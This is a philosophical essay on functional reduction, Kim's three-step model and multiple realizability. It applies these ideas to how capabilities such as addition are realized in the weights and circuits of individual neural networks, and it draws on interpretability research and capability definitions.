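# Functional reduction and what realizes AI capabilities in individual networks

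## Capabilities, networks and the idea of reduction

Functional reduction explains a property in more basic terms. One first defines the property by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects, and then looks for the lower-level thing that fills this role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the model with mental states such as pain in mind. He did not discuss artificial neural networks, but they raise the same problem in a form that is in some ways easier to study. A network may be able to translate, play chess or add numbers, but it consists only of a very long calculation. The problem is to find where in that calculation the ability to add is, and whether it is the same thing in every network that has it.

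### A network that adds

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum: *a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where the *x*s are the incoming numbers, the *w*s the weights and *b* the constant. The outputs *a*, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew for each input and exist only while the network processes it. The last layer gives each possible output a score. In a language model the possible outputs are tokens (words, pieces of words, single digits), and the model usually picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the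 process to get the next one.

Developers do not usually set a network's weights by hand. A training algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, so that the correct outputs receive higher scores. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting capabilities.

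People establish a network's capabilities from the outside, by scoring it on tasks. A capability here is what a system can do on a stated range of tasks, not just what it does on one occasion. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* gives the rules of a contest to train the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. The network receives a string such as 0001234567+0009876543= and must produce 0011111110 one digit at a time. An entry qualifies if it reaches 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums that were not in its training data.

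There are 10²⁰ such sums, so the test covers only a tiny fraction of them, and the statement "this network can add ten-digit numbers" goes well beyond the evidence. The test could miss a consistent failure on long carries, for example. When the two digits in a column sum to 9, an incoming carry turns the 9 into a 10 and passes on to the next column. By a rough count, only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums contain a carry that passes through three or more such columns in a row. A network that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score about 99.7% and easily qualify. Whether it "can add" is partly a matter of definition, but its answer to an untested sum depends on how it computes its answers, which the score doesn't measure.

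### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability studies how networks get their answers. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. They also describe an approach that works in the opposite direction, in which researchers start from a concept and search the network for components that correspond to it.

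A circuit is a part of a network, made up of attention heads, neurons and the connections among them, that carries out a computation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a four-layer transformer that adds two-digit numbers and was trained to keep its attention sparse, so that each position draws on only a few others. In the first layer, each digit of the answer draws on the input digits in its own column. In the next layer, it draws on the carry if there is one, much as in the column addition taught at school. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes a one-layer transformer that splits a sum into parallel streams, one per digit, and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. A single network may therefore use more than one procedure to add.

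Researchers use the word feature for a property that the network represents in its activations, such as "this column receives a carry". Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features in patterns across many neurons. A feature does not have to be something in the input. Satariyan (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that a small transformer trained on multiplication encodes the incoming carry at a blank position just before each digit of the answer. The network computes this carry, which is not in the question, as an intermediate step.

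A pattern that correlates with the carry might be a by-product that the network does not use. To find out, researchers change or remove an activation and observe the effect downstream. Suppose an activation in a network that adds numbers seems to hold the carry from the units column. The experimenter copies that activation from a run on 27 + 35, which has such a carry, into a run on 27 + 31, which has none. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 58 to 68, with the units digit correct and the tens digit one too high. If the answer stays at 58, the network must be getting its carry, or at least enough of it, from somewhere else.

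### Why say that a capability *is* something inside

If work of this kind succeeded for some network, it would identify a circuit that fetches the columns, adds them and handles the carries. One might then say that the network's ability to add simply is this circuit. One reason is that there is nothing else for the ability to be, since a copy of the weights adds too. In some networks, a person has even chosen the weights by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public ranking of tiny adding transformers, keeps a separate category for these. One example is *TinyAdder*, a two-layer transformer with 36 parameters that adds ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, according to the notes in its code. Its maker gave it the ability by choosing numbers and could presumably point to the ones responsible. A trained network also has weights responsible for its ability to add, but somebody has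 to discover which ones they are.

Another reason is that identity claims in science remove the need for some explanations. Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) uses light as an example. If light merely accompanies electromagnetic radiation, one can still ask what light is and why it accompanies the radiation. If light *is* electromagnetic radiation, these questions don't arise. Similarly, if a circuit in a network merely goes along with correct sums, the connection between them still has to be explained, whereas if the circuit is the adding, there is no further connection to explain.

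### Nagel's model

The standard account of such claims in the mid-twentieth century came from the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he treats reduction as a kind of explanation in which a theory from one domain explains the laws of another by implying them. His main example is the behaviour of gases. The Boyle–Charles law, which has no term for molecules, is *pV* = *kT*, where *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *T* its absolute temperature and *k* a constant for a given mass of gas.

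The kinetic theory treats a gas as a great many tiny, perfectly elastic molecules that fly about, collide and strike the walls of the container. If we add a statistical assumption about how their positions and velocities are distributed, and take the pressure to be the average momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls, we can derive *pV* = 2*E*/3 from mechanics, where *E* is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The left side matches that of the Boyle–Charles law, *pV* = *kT*. But the premises do not contain the term "temperature", and a valid derivation cannot (some logical trivialities aside) introduce a term that its premises lack. Nagel's derivation therefore needs a further postulate, 2*E*/3 = *kT*, with which the law follows at once.

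Nagel drew two formal conditions from this. Connectability requires assumptions that link each term found only in the reduced theory with terms of the reducing theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory together with these links. Nagel did not think the link between temperature and molecular energy followed from the meanings of the words, since people who say that the milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules. He thought that whether it was a convention or a factual hypothesis depended on how one sets out the theory. Philosophers now call such links bridge laws, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that the term was not Nagel's own.

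Nagel was writing about physics, but his scheme is fairly easy to apply to networks. The reduced "theory" would consist of generalisations about capabilities, which might include, say, that networks that can add learn to subtract faster than networks that cannot. The reducing theory would describe weights and activations. The bridge law would be that a network can add if and only if it contains mechanism M. One could then hope to derive the generalisation about subtraction from facts about M.

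### Pain in humans and octopuses

Everything here rests on there being one M. Putnam's paper is the source of the best-known reason to doubt that there will be. Its target was a theory popular in the 1950s, according to which sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H₂O. The argument that grew out of it has three premises, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* states roughly as follows:

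1. Mental kinds such as pain are multiply realizable, meaning that physically different states can realize the same mental kind.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realizable, it is not identical to any physical kind.
3. If mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds, psychology does not reduce to physical science.

Putnam himself argued against identifying mental states with physical states. Later writers extended his argument to reduction and introduced much of the vocabulary, including "realizers" for what he called the different physical "correlates" of pain.

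Putnam argued that pain has many realizers by pointing out how much the brain-state theory requires. Its defender would have to find a single physical-chemical state that occurs in the brain of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus whenever the animal is in pain, and that could not occur in any physically possible creature incapable of pain. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved from different kinds of cells into nearly identical structures, and evolution might likewise have produced the same physical state for pain throughout the universe. But he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. The theory also covered every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses.

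This is an argument from plausibility, and its weak point is the word "different", since any two brains differ in some respects and resemble each other in others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The animals could see to some extent, which looks like one capacity with two realizers. Sceptics reply that they saw much worse than normal ferrets and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex. On that reading, the capacity is not quite the same and the realizer is not clearly different. The same two doubts apply to the claim that two networks add in different ways.

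The premise about identity is harder to reject. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing could have one without the other. So if pain were the firing of C-fibres (philosophers' stock example of what happens in humans in pain), an octopus without C-fibres could not be in pain. The obvious reply is to count "the human state or the octopus state" as one physical state. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc, and Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave a reason for rejecting it.

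Jerry Fodor extended the argument from psychology to every science above physics. Let *S*₁ → *S*₂ be a law of such a science. Reducing it in the strict sense requires bridge laws *S*₁ ⇄ *P*₁ and *S*₂ ⇄ *P*₂ that run both ways, together with a physical law *P*₁ → *P*₂. An example from economics is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Some payments involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some a signature on a cheque. Fodor called a physical description that covered them all "wildly disjunctive", and a bridge law would have to cover every possible form of money as well as the actual ones. The statement *S* ⇄ *P*₁ or *P*₂ or … or *P*ₙ may be true, but Fodor denied that it is a law. For comparison, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but it does not seem to be a further law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction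 causes carbohydrate-synthesis-or-heat.

Fodor still accepted token physicalism, the view that each particular payment or pain is a physical event. He rejected the further demand that higher-level kinds match physical kinds. He also thought that philosophers had mistaken the purpose of reduction, which was to explain the physical mechanisms by which events come to obey the higher-level laws. This can succeed case by case, even where the mechanisms have little in common. Interpretability research fits that description rather well.

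The remaining premise, that non-identity implies irreducibility, depends on how much a bridge law must establish. Nagel had noted that a link may run only one way, in the form "if *P*, then *S*". Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that Nagel's model needs no more than this, and many different realizers can each be sufficient for the same pain. But one-way links limit what can be derived, as Nagel partly saw. To derive "everything in pain avoids its cause", one has to get from pain to some physical state, and a link that runs only from the physical state to pain does not allow that step. One can derive only that creatures in physical state *P*₁ avoid the cause, which is a law about creatures of one physical makeup.

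Fodor thought machines would make the problem worse. If automata can satisfy psychological descriptions, he wrote, there are probably vast numbers of them, since equivalent automata can be built from practically anything. Trained networks vary at another level. Two networks may run on identical chips and differ only in their weights, so the realizers in question are circuits, and researchers can check whether they differ. Besides the sparse adding network described above, the same researchers trained an ordinary one, which also got the sums right but with its attention scattered widely over the input. A difference in attention patterns does not establish a difference in method, but other work has found networks that do a related kind of addition with no carries, using Fourier transforms. If such differences are real and common, there is no single M to put in the bridge law. It is then unclear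 whether addition can be reduced at all, or only one network at a time, with adding identified as different circuits in different networks.

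## Kim's three steps of functional reduction

Kim thought the argument from multiple realization was largely irrelevant to reduction, whatever its force against Nagel. Putnam and Fodor gave reasons to doubt that the bridge laws Nagel required exist, but this matters only if reduction needs bridge laws. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) set out a model that he believed does not need them and that allows a property to have any number of realizers.

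Kim was writing about emergence. Early in the twentieth century, thinkers such as the philosopher Samuel Alexander and the biologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that everything in nature consists of matter, but that some properties of complex things are new in the sense that no one could predict or explain them even with complete knowledge of the parts. Kim wanted to clarify this claim. He proposed that emergent properties are the ones that cannot be reduced, so he needed a model on which reducing a property makes it predictable and explainable.

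### From the gene to DNA

Suppose we want to reduce a property *E* to a domain *B* of more basic properties, the reduction base. Kim's model has three steps:

1. Functionalize *E*, which means defining it by its causal role. Having *E* is having some property *P* in *B* such that (i) *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ cause *P* to occur, and (ii) *P* causes *F*₁, …, *F*ₘ to occur.
2. Find the realizers of *E*, which are the properties in *B* that satisfy (i) and (ii).
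3. Find a theory, at the level of *B*, that explains how the realizers do this causal work.

The *C*s are the causes that help to define *E* and the *F*s are the effects, and Kim allows either list to be empty. Because *P* is a variable, the definition requires that some property play this causal role but leaves open which one. Different systems can therefore have *E* through different properties, so the search for realizers may concern one system on one occasion, or a class of systems of the same species or "structure type".

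Kim illustrates the steps with the gene, an example he admits is simplistic. To be a gene is to be some mechanism that transmits observable characteristics from parents to offspring. After many years of research, biologists found that DNA does this. Molecular biology explains how. Each strand of a DNA molecule serves as a template for a new partner strand, so cells can copy the molecule, and the order of its bases determines which proteins a cell can make. Kim says we may then claim to have reduced the gene to DNA.

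The reduction depends a good deal on which of the known causes and effects of *E* are chosen to define it and which are treated as further facts about it. Kim thought that empirical knowledge could guide this choice, and that the line between the two was vague and liable to shift. His own definition of the gene changed between 1999 and 2005. Taken literally, the 1999 version might also cover parents who teach their children to speak, since a child's accent is an observable characteristic. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim defined a gene as a mechanism that encodes and transmits genetic information (quoted at length in Endicott 2023, *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*). This excludes the parents, but it uses the word "genetic", which would itself need defining.

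Kim's model could be applied to networks, though Kim did not do this. For example, a network that adds might have the property of holding a carry from the units column. Having this property means having some pattern of activations that occurs because the units digits sum to ten or more, and that makes the tens digit of the answer one higher. Researchers look for the realizer by copying activations from one run into another. The explanatory theory would then explain how the earlier weights produce the pattern and how the later weights use it to raise the tens digit.

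### Explaining and predicting pain

Kim's best-known worked example is pain. In the version that Endicott quotes from the 2005 book, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be in pain is, by definition, to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes winces and groans.
2. In humans, tissue damage causes C-fibre stimulation, which in turn causes winces and groans.
3. Jones's C-fibres are firing at time *t*.
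4. Therefore, Jones is in pain at *t*.

Line 1 is a definition, line 2 a generalisation from physiology, and line 3 an observation about one person. Endicott spells out how line 4 follows from them. We assume Jones is human, so by line 2, if his C-fibres are firing, their firing is something that damage causes and that causes wincing. By line 3, they are firing. So Jones has a particular property, C-fibre stimulation, with these causes and effects. It follows that he has some property with these causes and effects, and by line 1 that is all it takes to be in pain.

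Endicott writes the causal claims as conditionals about what damage would do, so Jones could be in pain without any damage if his C-fibres fired for some other reason.

The word "pain" appears in line 1 and in the conclusion, but not in the lines between. Kim fills this gap with a definition, whereas Nagel filled the same gap in the case of temperature with a postulate.

Without line 3, we can still derive that any human whose C-fibres are firing is in pain. In a Nagel reduction, a statement of this kind is a premise, but Kim thought the emergentists wanted someone to explain it, and to say why this condition of the nerves goes with pain and not with an itch or a tickle. On Kim's model, the answer is that pain is whatever state has certain causes and effects, and in humans C-fibre stimulation has them. If skin irritation caused a state that made people scratch, that state would be an itch.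 How firing C-fibres make someone wince is a further question for physiology, and the explanatory theory should answer it.

Prediction works in much the same way. Kim distinguished inductive from theoretical prediction. If a certain kind of pain has always accompanied a certain brain state, we can predict inductively that it will do so again. The emergentists accepted this, but they denied that anyone could predict the pain theoretically, from knowledge of the brain alone. Kim argued that bridge laws provide only inductive predictions, because each one adds a fact about the higher-level property to the theory of the base. A definition adds no such fact. With the definition, somebody who knew enough about the causal relations in the base could identify the realizers and work out when a system would have *E*.

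Kim connected theoretical prediction with design. He thought we could imagine building new devices that perceive, reason and use information to guide behaviour, and that arguably we already had, in robots and other computer-run machines. But he thought we had no idea how to begin designing a device with conscious experiences, except by duplicating something already conscious. Trained networks complicate the connection between prediction and design, because their developers make systems with new capacities, usually without understanding how these work. The developers do know the base far better than any physiologist knows a brain. Given the weights, anyone with enough computing power can calculate what the network will do with any particular input. But the developers lack a description of the calculation short enough to understand.

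Kim did not think the pain example would succeed, because he believed that the way pain feels is an intrinsic property, which a definition by causes and effects would leave out. He thought such qualities of experience were the best candidates for emergence. The example shows only that if we could define pain by its role, the rest of the reduction would follow. Abilities such as adding look more promising, since they seem to consist in what a system does.

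### One event or two?

Explaining why Jones is in pain does not by itself make the world simpler, because pain could still be something additional to the firing of his C-fibres. Kim thought that a full reduction must rule this out, so that if we have reduced *X* to *Y*, *X* is nothing over and above *Y*.

Kim began with single instances. Suppose a system has *E* because it has *Q*, one of *E*'s realizers. By definition, having *E* is having some property that fills a certain causal role, and in this instance the property is *Q*. Kim concluded that the system's having *E* in this instance just is its having *Q*.

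One may object that having some property or other that fills the role is different from having *Q*, just as owning a pet is different from owning a cat. In reply, Kim appealed to what he called the causal inheritance principle. If a system has a functional property *E* on some occasion by having its realizer *Q*, then, according to this principle, this instance of *E* has the same causal powers as this instance of *Q*. No effect could then distinguish the two instances, and Kim saw no point in counting them as two.

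Kim had a further motive, which Bregant describes in *The Limits of Functional Reduction*. Suppose Jones winces, and his C-fibre stimulation was enough to cause it. If his pain is a separate event that was also enough to cause it, the wince has two complete causes, and the physical one seems to make the pain causally redundant. Identifying the pain with the stimulation leaves only one cause. Bregant thinks this has a drawback, since the pain then has only its realizer's causal powers and none of its own.

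The argument depends mostly on this principle, which Kim supports chiefly by saying that it is hard to see how one could avoid it. Some philosophers accept only that an instance of *E* has *some* of its realizer's powers. The firing of Jones's C-fibres does more than cause winces and groans. For instance, it uses up energy and could be detected by an electrode. If his pain is the firing, these are effects of his pain too. But someone who doubted the identity could say that only the effects in the definition belong to the pain, and that the pain is therefore something less than the firing. Kim says that sameness of powers puts strong pressure on us to identify the two instances, which seems fair. But it doesn't prove that they are identical, because anyone who doubts the identity has a similar reason to doubt that the powers are the same.

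The same choice arises inside a network, where an activation pattern that holds a carry may also affect how confident the network is about the next digit. By Kim's principle, the change in confidence is also an effect of holding the carry. But the principle covers only instances of *E*, and doesn't settle what happens to the property itself when its instances have different realizers.

### Lewis's version

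The idea of defining something by its role and then looking for what fills that role predates Kim's model. Khalidi (2005), in *Against Functional Reductionism in Cognitive Science*, credits the strategy to the American philosopher David Lewis, and Bregant suspects that Kim's model only slightly modifies the theory that Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong developed. According to Endicott, Lewis outlined two steps in 1966. First, philosophers analyse the concept of, say, pain and find that it is the concept of a state with a certain causal role. Then scientists discover which physical state has that role.

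Lewis later made the procedure precise, as Lorenzetti (2023) explains in *Functionalism, Reductionism, and Levels of Reality*. We first write the higher-level theory as one long sentence, *T*(τ₁, …, τₙ), where the τs are the terms it introduces. We then replace these terms with variables to get *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). If exactly one sequence of things satisfies this formula, we can define τ₁ as its first member, τ₂ as its second, and so on. If a lower-level theory with its own terms ρ₁, …, ρₙ implies that the things these terms name, in that order, uniquely satisfy the formula, it follows that τ₁ = ρ₁, τ₂ = ρ₂, and so on.

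The case of a single term is simple. Let *T*(*x*) be "*x* transmits characteristics from parents to offspring". By definition, the gene is the one thing that satisfies *T*(*x*). Molecular biology implies that this thing is DNA, so the gene is DNA. This last statement is a bridge law, but here it is the conclusion of the argument.

Lewis's method can define many terms at once, which is useful in psychology because the effects of pain depend on what the person believes and wants, and beliefs and desires need defining too. The method also requires that only one thing fill each role, and Lewis secured this by narrowing the roles, for example to pain in humans. Kim's definition requires only that at least one property fill the role.

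The most obvious difference is Kim's explanatory theory. Endicott writes that Kim added this step in 2005 to a model that had only two steps in 1998, but the 1999 paper already contains it. Endicott gives two reasons for including it. First, the argument about Jones would still be valid if C-fibre stimulation caused wincing as a brute fact that nothing in physics or chemistry could explain. A reduction that stopped at the realizer would therefore be compatible with the kind of emergence that Kim wanted to exclude. Second, the explanation is part of the evidence that we have found the right realizer.

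The history of the gene illustrates the second reason. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change the inherited traits of another. Many biologists still suspected that proteins were responsible, partly because DNA seemed too simple to carry so much information. The double helix of 1953 suggested how DNA could carry it, and did much to settle the question. Endicott argues that explanations of this type always work by describing a system's parts, which would make interpretability research a natural source of them.

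### What does "pain" refer to?

People who agree on the role, the realizer and the explanation can still disagree about what they have reduced pain to. Endicott separates two views. On the first, pain is reduced to a functional property, that of having some state or other that fills the role. C-fibre stimulation fills the role in humans, but it is not what pain is. On the second, pain is the state that fills the role, so in humans it is reduced to a physical property, C-fibre stimulation. Both views replace pain, as something with a nature of its own, with something we can define by causes and effects. Both therefore make the world simpler, the second more so than the first.

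Kim wanted the physical view, although his formula, with its "some property *P* such that", reads like a statement of the functional one. According to Endicott, he got there by treating "the property of having property *Q*" as another way of referring to *Q*. *Kim's Functionalism* (David 1997) explains the position by distinguishing between properties and concepts. On Kim's view, the *concept* of pain is functional, but the states it applies to are physical and differ between species. Bregant compares this to how we describe people. Somebody who has shaken hands with George Bush may prefer to say that he has shaken hands with the president of the United States, because the office is what interests his listeners, but both descriptions refer to the same man.

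This answers a worry about how one property could be both the realizer and what it realizes, but the resulting identity is weaker than scientific identities are usually taken to be. The American philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that scientific identities, if true, are necessary, so water could not have been anything other than H₂O. Kim accepted that his identities are not necessary in this way. If the laws of nature had been different, some other molecule might have played DNA's role, and the concept of a gene would have picked out that molecule. The concept is guaranteed to pick out the same thing only in worlds with our basic laws.

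It follows that "the ability to add" may refer to a trained network's property of having some circuit that produces correct sums, or to the circuit itself. If it refers to the property of having such a circuit, networks with quite different circuits share the ability. The earlier argument for identifying a capability with something inside a network depends on the second meaning, under which networks with different circuits would have different properties that fall under the same concept.

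### Are there really no bridge laws?

Kim's most disputed claim is that his model uses no bridge laws. He thought a reduction that relied on them would achieve very little, because many dualists could accept it. Leibniz, for example, believed that mind and body never affect each other but that God had coordinated them perfectly. On this view, the laws connecting pain with bodily states would still hold, and a Nagel reduction might well succeed.

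Max Kistler argues, in French in *Réduction fonctionnelle et réduction logique* (2000) and in English in *Is Functional Reduction Logical Reduction?* (2005), that Kim's own model is in no better position. He attributes to Kim a standard he calls logical reduction, which says that we should be able to derive the higher-level property from the facts about the base using only logic and mathematics.

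Kistler thinks this standard is too strict. The mass of a table surely reduces to the masses of its parts, but it is not exactly their sum. When parts bind together, the whole has slightly less mass than the parts had separately, by an amount that corresponds to the binding energy. We know this from physics, not arithmetic, so the standard would make the table's mass irreducible.

He then argues that functional reduction fails to meet the standard. Suppose that an organism has a property *F* in the base, and that having *M* is, by definition, having some base property that meets a causal condition *D*. To deduce that the organism has *M*, we also need to know that *F* meets *D*, which only empirical research can establish. According to Kistler, Kim therefore depends on a local bridge law of the form *S* → (*M* ↔ *P*), meaning that in systems of kind *S*, something has *M* if and only if it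 has *P*. Functional reduction would then be Nagel's model applied to one kind of system at a time.

Kistler is right that the argument needs this piece of information and that logic cannot provide it. In the example of Jones, it is line 2, which describes the causes and effects of C-fibre stimulation without mentioning pain. Kim claimed that facts of this kind are enough once we have the definition. Line 2 and the definition together imply half of the local bridge law, that humans with firing C-fibres are in pain. To show the other half, that humans in pain always have firing C-fibres, we must add that nothing else in humans fills the role. Lewis's version has the same structure. Lorenzetti notes that Jeremy Butterfield and Henrique Gomes, who have recently revived it, see an advantage in deducing the bridge laws instead of postulating them. So a functional reduction does have bridge laws,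 but they do not have to be among its premises.

This reply works only if we can describe the role in the vocabulary of the base. Fazekas (2009) argues in *Reconsidering the Role of Bridge Laws In Inter-Theoretical Reductions* that in general we cannot. Different theories deal with different entities, which do not usually have causes and effects in common, so without bridge laws we can define an entity by its role only within its own theory. Line 2 seems harmless because a physiologist can describe a wince as a movement of muscles. But the definition of the gene uses "observable characteristics", which is not a term of molecular biology, and somebody has to connect it to molecules before DNA can satisfy the definition. This seems to me the more serious objection, since it applies to Kim's first step and not to his second.

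Fazekas's objection has less force for networks than for genes, at least for simple tasks. The digits that go into and come out of an adding network are the same items in a description of the task as in a description of the computation. The only extra link is the convention that a string such as 0011111110 stands for a number, which the people who set the task stipulate. But for an ability such as translating faithfully, the role involves what sentences mean, and no one has defined meaning in terms of weights and activations, so the objection applies in full.

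Marras (2006), in *Emergence and reduction*, holds that Kim's model and Nagel's differ only superficially. On either model, he argues, explaining a property in terms of its base differs from identifying it with its base, and a property explained this way might still be distinct from its base. Kim's defenders have replied that Marras does not show that functional reduction must use bridge laws, and that even if it did use them, it would be a genuine alternative to Nagel's model. The second reply has some merit, because a Nagel reduction can be complete while the link between the two levels remains unexplained, whereas Kim's third step requires an explanation of why the realizer fills the role.

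### The puzzle of identity

Suppose that a reduction succeeds, and that human pain is C-fibre stimulation. Identity is symmetric, so C-fibre stimulation is also human pain. But reduction seems to run in only one direction, since we would say that physiologists had reduced pain to C-fibre stimulation, not the reverse, and we would think of the stimulation as more basic. If the two are identical, how can one be more basic than the other?

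Lorenzetti calls this the puzzle of identity. Raphael van Riel raised it in 2013 for reduction in general, but Lorenzetti thinks it is more pressing for functional reduction in Lewis's form, where the identities follow from the method. Someone who reduces pain only to a functional property does not face the puzzle, because on that view pain and C-fibre stimulation are two properties. One could also avoid it by giving up the idea that reduction has a direction, though Lorenzetti finds this counterintuitive.

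Van Riel's solution, as Lorenzetti presents it, is that "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" refer to the same thing but differ in meaning, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Swapping the two names in a sentence of the form "*a* reduces to *b*" can therefore make it false. Lorenzetti objects that this explains how the two differ but not why one would be more basic than the other. The evening star, for example, is not more basic than the morning star.

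Lorenzetti locates the order between levels in our descriptions. For example, a narrowly localised wave packet in quantum mechanics has an average position and momentum that change almost exactly as Newton's second law requires. If being a classical particle is just behaving this way, the packet is the particle, and we are describing one thing at two levels. Following the philosopher Christian List, Lorenzetti treats a level as a language together with the set of possible worlds that settle the truth of every sentence in it. One level is lower than another if there is a function from its worlds onto the other's, so that the lower-level facts determine the higher-level ones.

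Under this definition, two levels can determine each other. This happens when each higher-level world corresponds to exactly one lower-level world, because the function then has an inverse. The order runs only one way when some higher-level world corresponds to more than one lower-level world.

In a network that adds numbers, many slightly different activation patterns would all count as holding a carry from the units column. The activations and weights are enough to work out whether the network is holding a carry, but knowing that it is holding one is not enough to work out the activations. On any given run, the carry and the activation pattern may still be the same thing, and the description in terms of activations is more basic because more follows from it.

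## Defining a capability by its causal role

Pain is temporary, and so is a carry in a network's activations, but a network is able to add even when it isn't working on a sum. The realizer of this ability must therefore lie in what stays the same between sums, namely the weights and the arrangement of the layers. The question "What is 23 + 34?" does not cause a network to be able to add. Training usually does, but if the definition required training, networks with hand-chosen weights, such as *TinyAdder*, would not count as able to add. Kim's definition allows the list of causes to be empty, so we can define the ability by its effects alone, as a property that makes a network respond to sums in a certain way.

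It is less clear what "a certain way" should cover. It might cover only the network's answers, the answers it would give if it were trying, or both its answers and the steps it takes to reach them. These three definitions give different results for a giant table of sums, a network that can add but refuses to, and a network that needs outside software.

### Correct answers

Machine-learning researchers usually define capabilities by performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about transferring capabilities between models, does so formally. Let *Q* be a distribution of questions *q*, let *P* be a distribution of prompts *p* in which to put them, and let *m* be a measure of how well the model *M* answers. The model has the capability if

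E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ,

where E is the average over questions and prompts and τ is a baseline. The average must also be significantly above the baseline and survive small changes of wording. Paradigm's contest has much the same form, with *m* equal to 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise, and a threshold of 99%.

Other papers vary this approach. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar questions, because a single failure may only mean that the wording was ambiguous or the scoring program misread the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) judges capability one question at a time, by whether the model's probability of solving the question within a computational budget is high enough to exclude lucky guesses.

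For addition, these differences matter less than the choice of *Q*. Suppose that in Paradigm's contest every number with up to ten digits is equally likely. A network that failed whenever both numbers were below a million would get about one sum in a hundred million wrong, even though most sums people do are of this kind. So on the input–output definition, "this network can add" is incomplete until we state a range of sums, how often each kind comes up, and a threshold.

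### What a network would do if it tried

Philosophers have long considered a conditional analysis of human abilities, which says that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this analysis to networks in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from a view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing among high-scoring tokens, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

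They object that a model can be reliably right by coincidence. If we tell a language model to output 57 whatever we ask, and then ask for 23 + 34, it will give the right answer without adding. They also cite BERT, an early language model from Google that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that it did so largely by rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

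Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can add if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably the correct sum when the best explanation of that output is that the model was trying to add. They use "trying" for convenience and do not claim that models have a will. In practice, they test for trying by changing the question. The output should change when the change is relevant to the sum, as when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when it is irrelevant, as when "plus" replaces "+". The model that we told to output 57 fails because it would still output 57 if we replaced 23 with 24. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and scores the rest. A model can still try to add and get the wrong sum, since the test does not depend on whether the output is correct.

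### Naming the steps

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register to explain the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, for example, and follows a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it is made of mechanical parts or silicon. The input–output definition of adding belongs to the computational level, while a process definition also includes part of the algorithm.

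For addition in columns, let *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ be the digits in column *i*, counting from 0 on the right, and let *c*ᵢ be the carry into that column, with *c*₀ = 0. The answer's digit in column *i* is the remainder when *x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ is divided by ten, and the next carry, *c*ᵢ₊₁, is 1 if this sum is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. On the process definition, a network can add if it gives correct answers and has internal states *N*₁, *N*₂, … such that *N*ᵢ occurs exactly when *c*ᵢ = 1 and raises the answer's digit in column *i* by one (with 9 becoming 0). The *N*s are variables, like those in Lewis's method, so any activation patterns with these causes and effects can realize them.

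*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper about language models that also process images, builds intermediate steps into a definition in a different way. It defines a model's capability on a step *X* as

Cap(*X*; *a*) = P(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*)),

which is the probability that the model gets *X* right when experimenters put the steps on which *X* depends into state *a*. They can leave the earlier steps alone, supply correct results for them, or supply false ones. The paper treats a model's performance after false results as a measure of its resilience. If we apply this to the tens digit of a sum, however, resilience is a bad sign, since a false carry should spoil the answer of a network that adds by carrying.

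### A table of sums

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them behaved intelligently.

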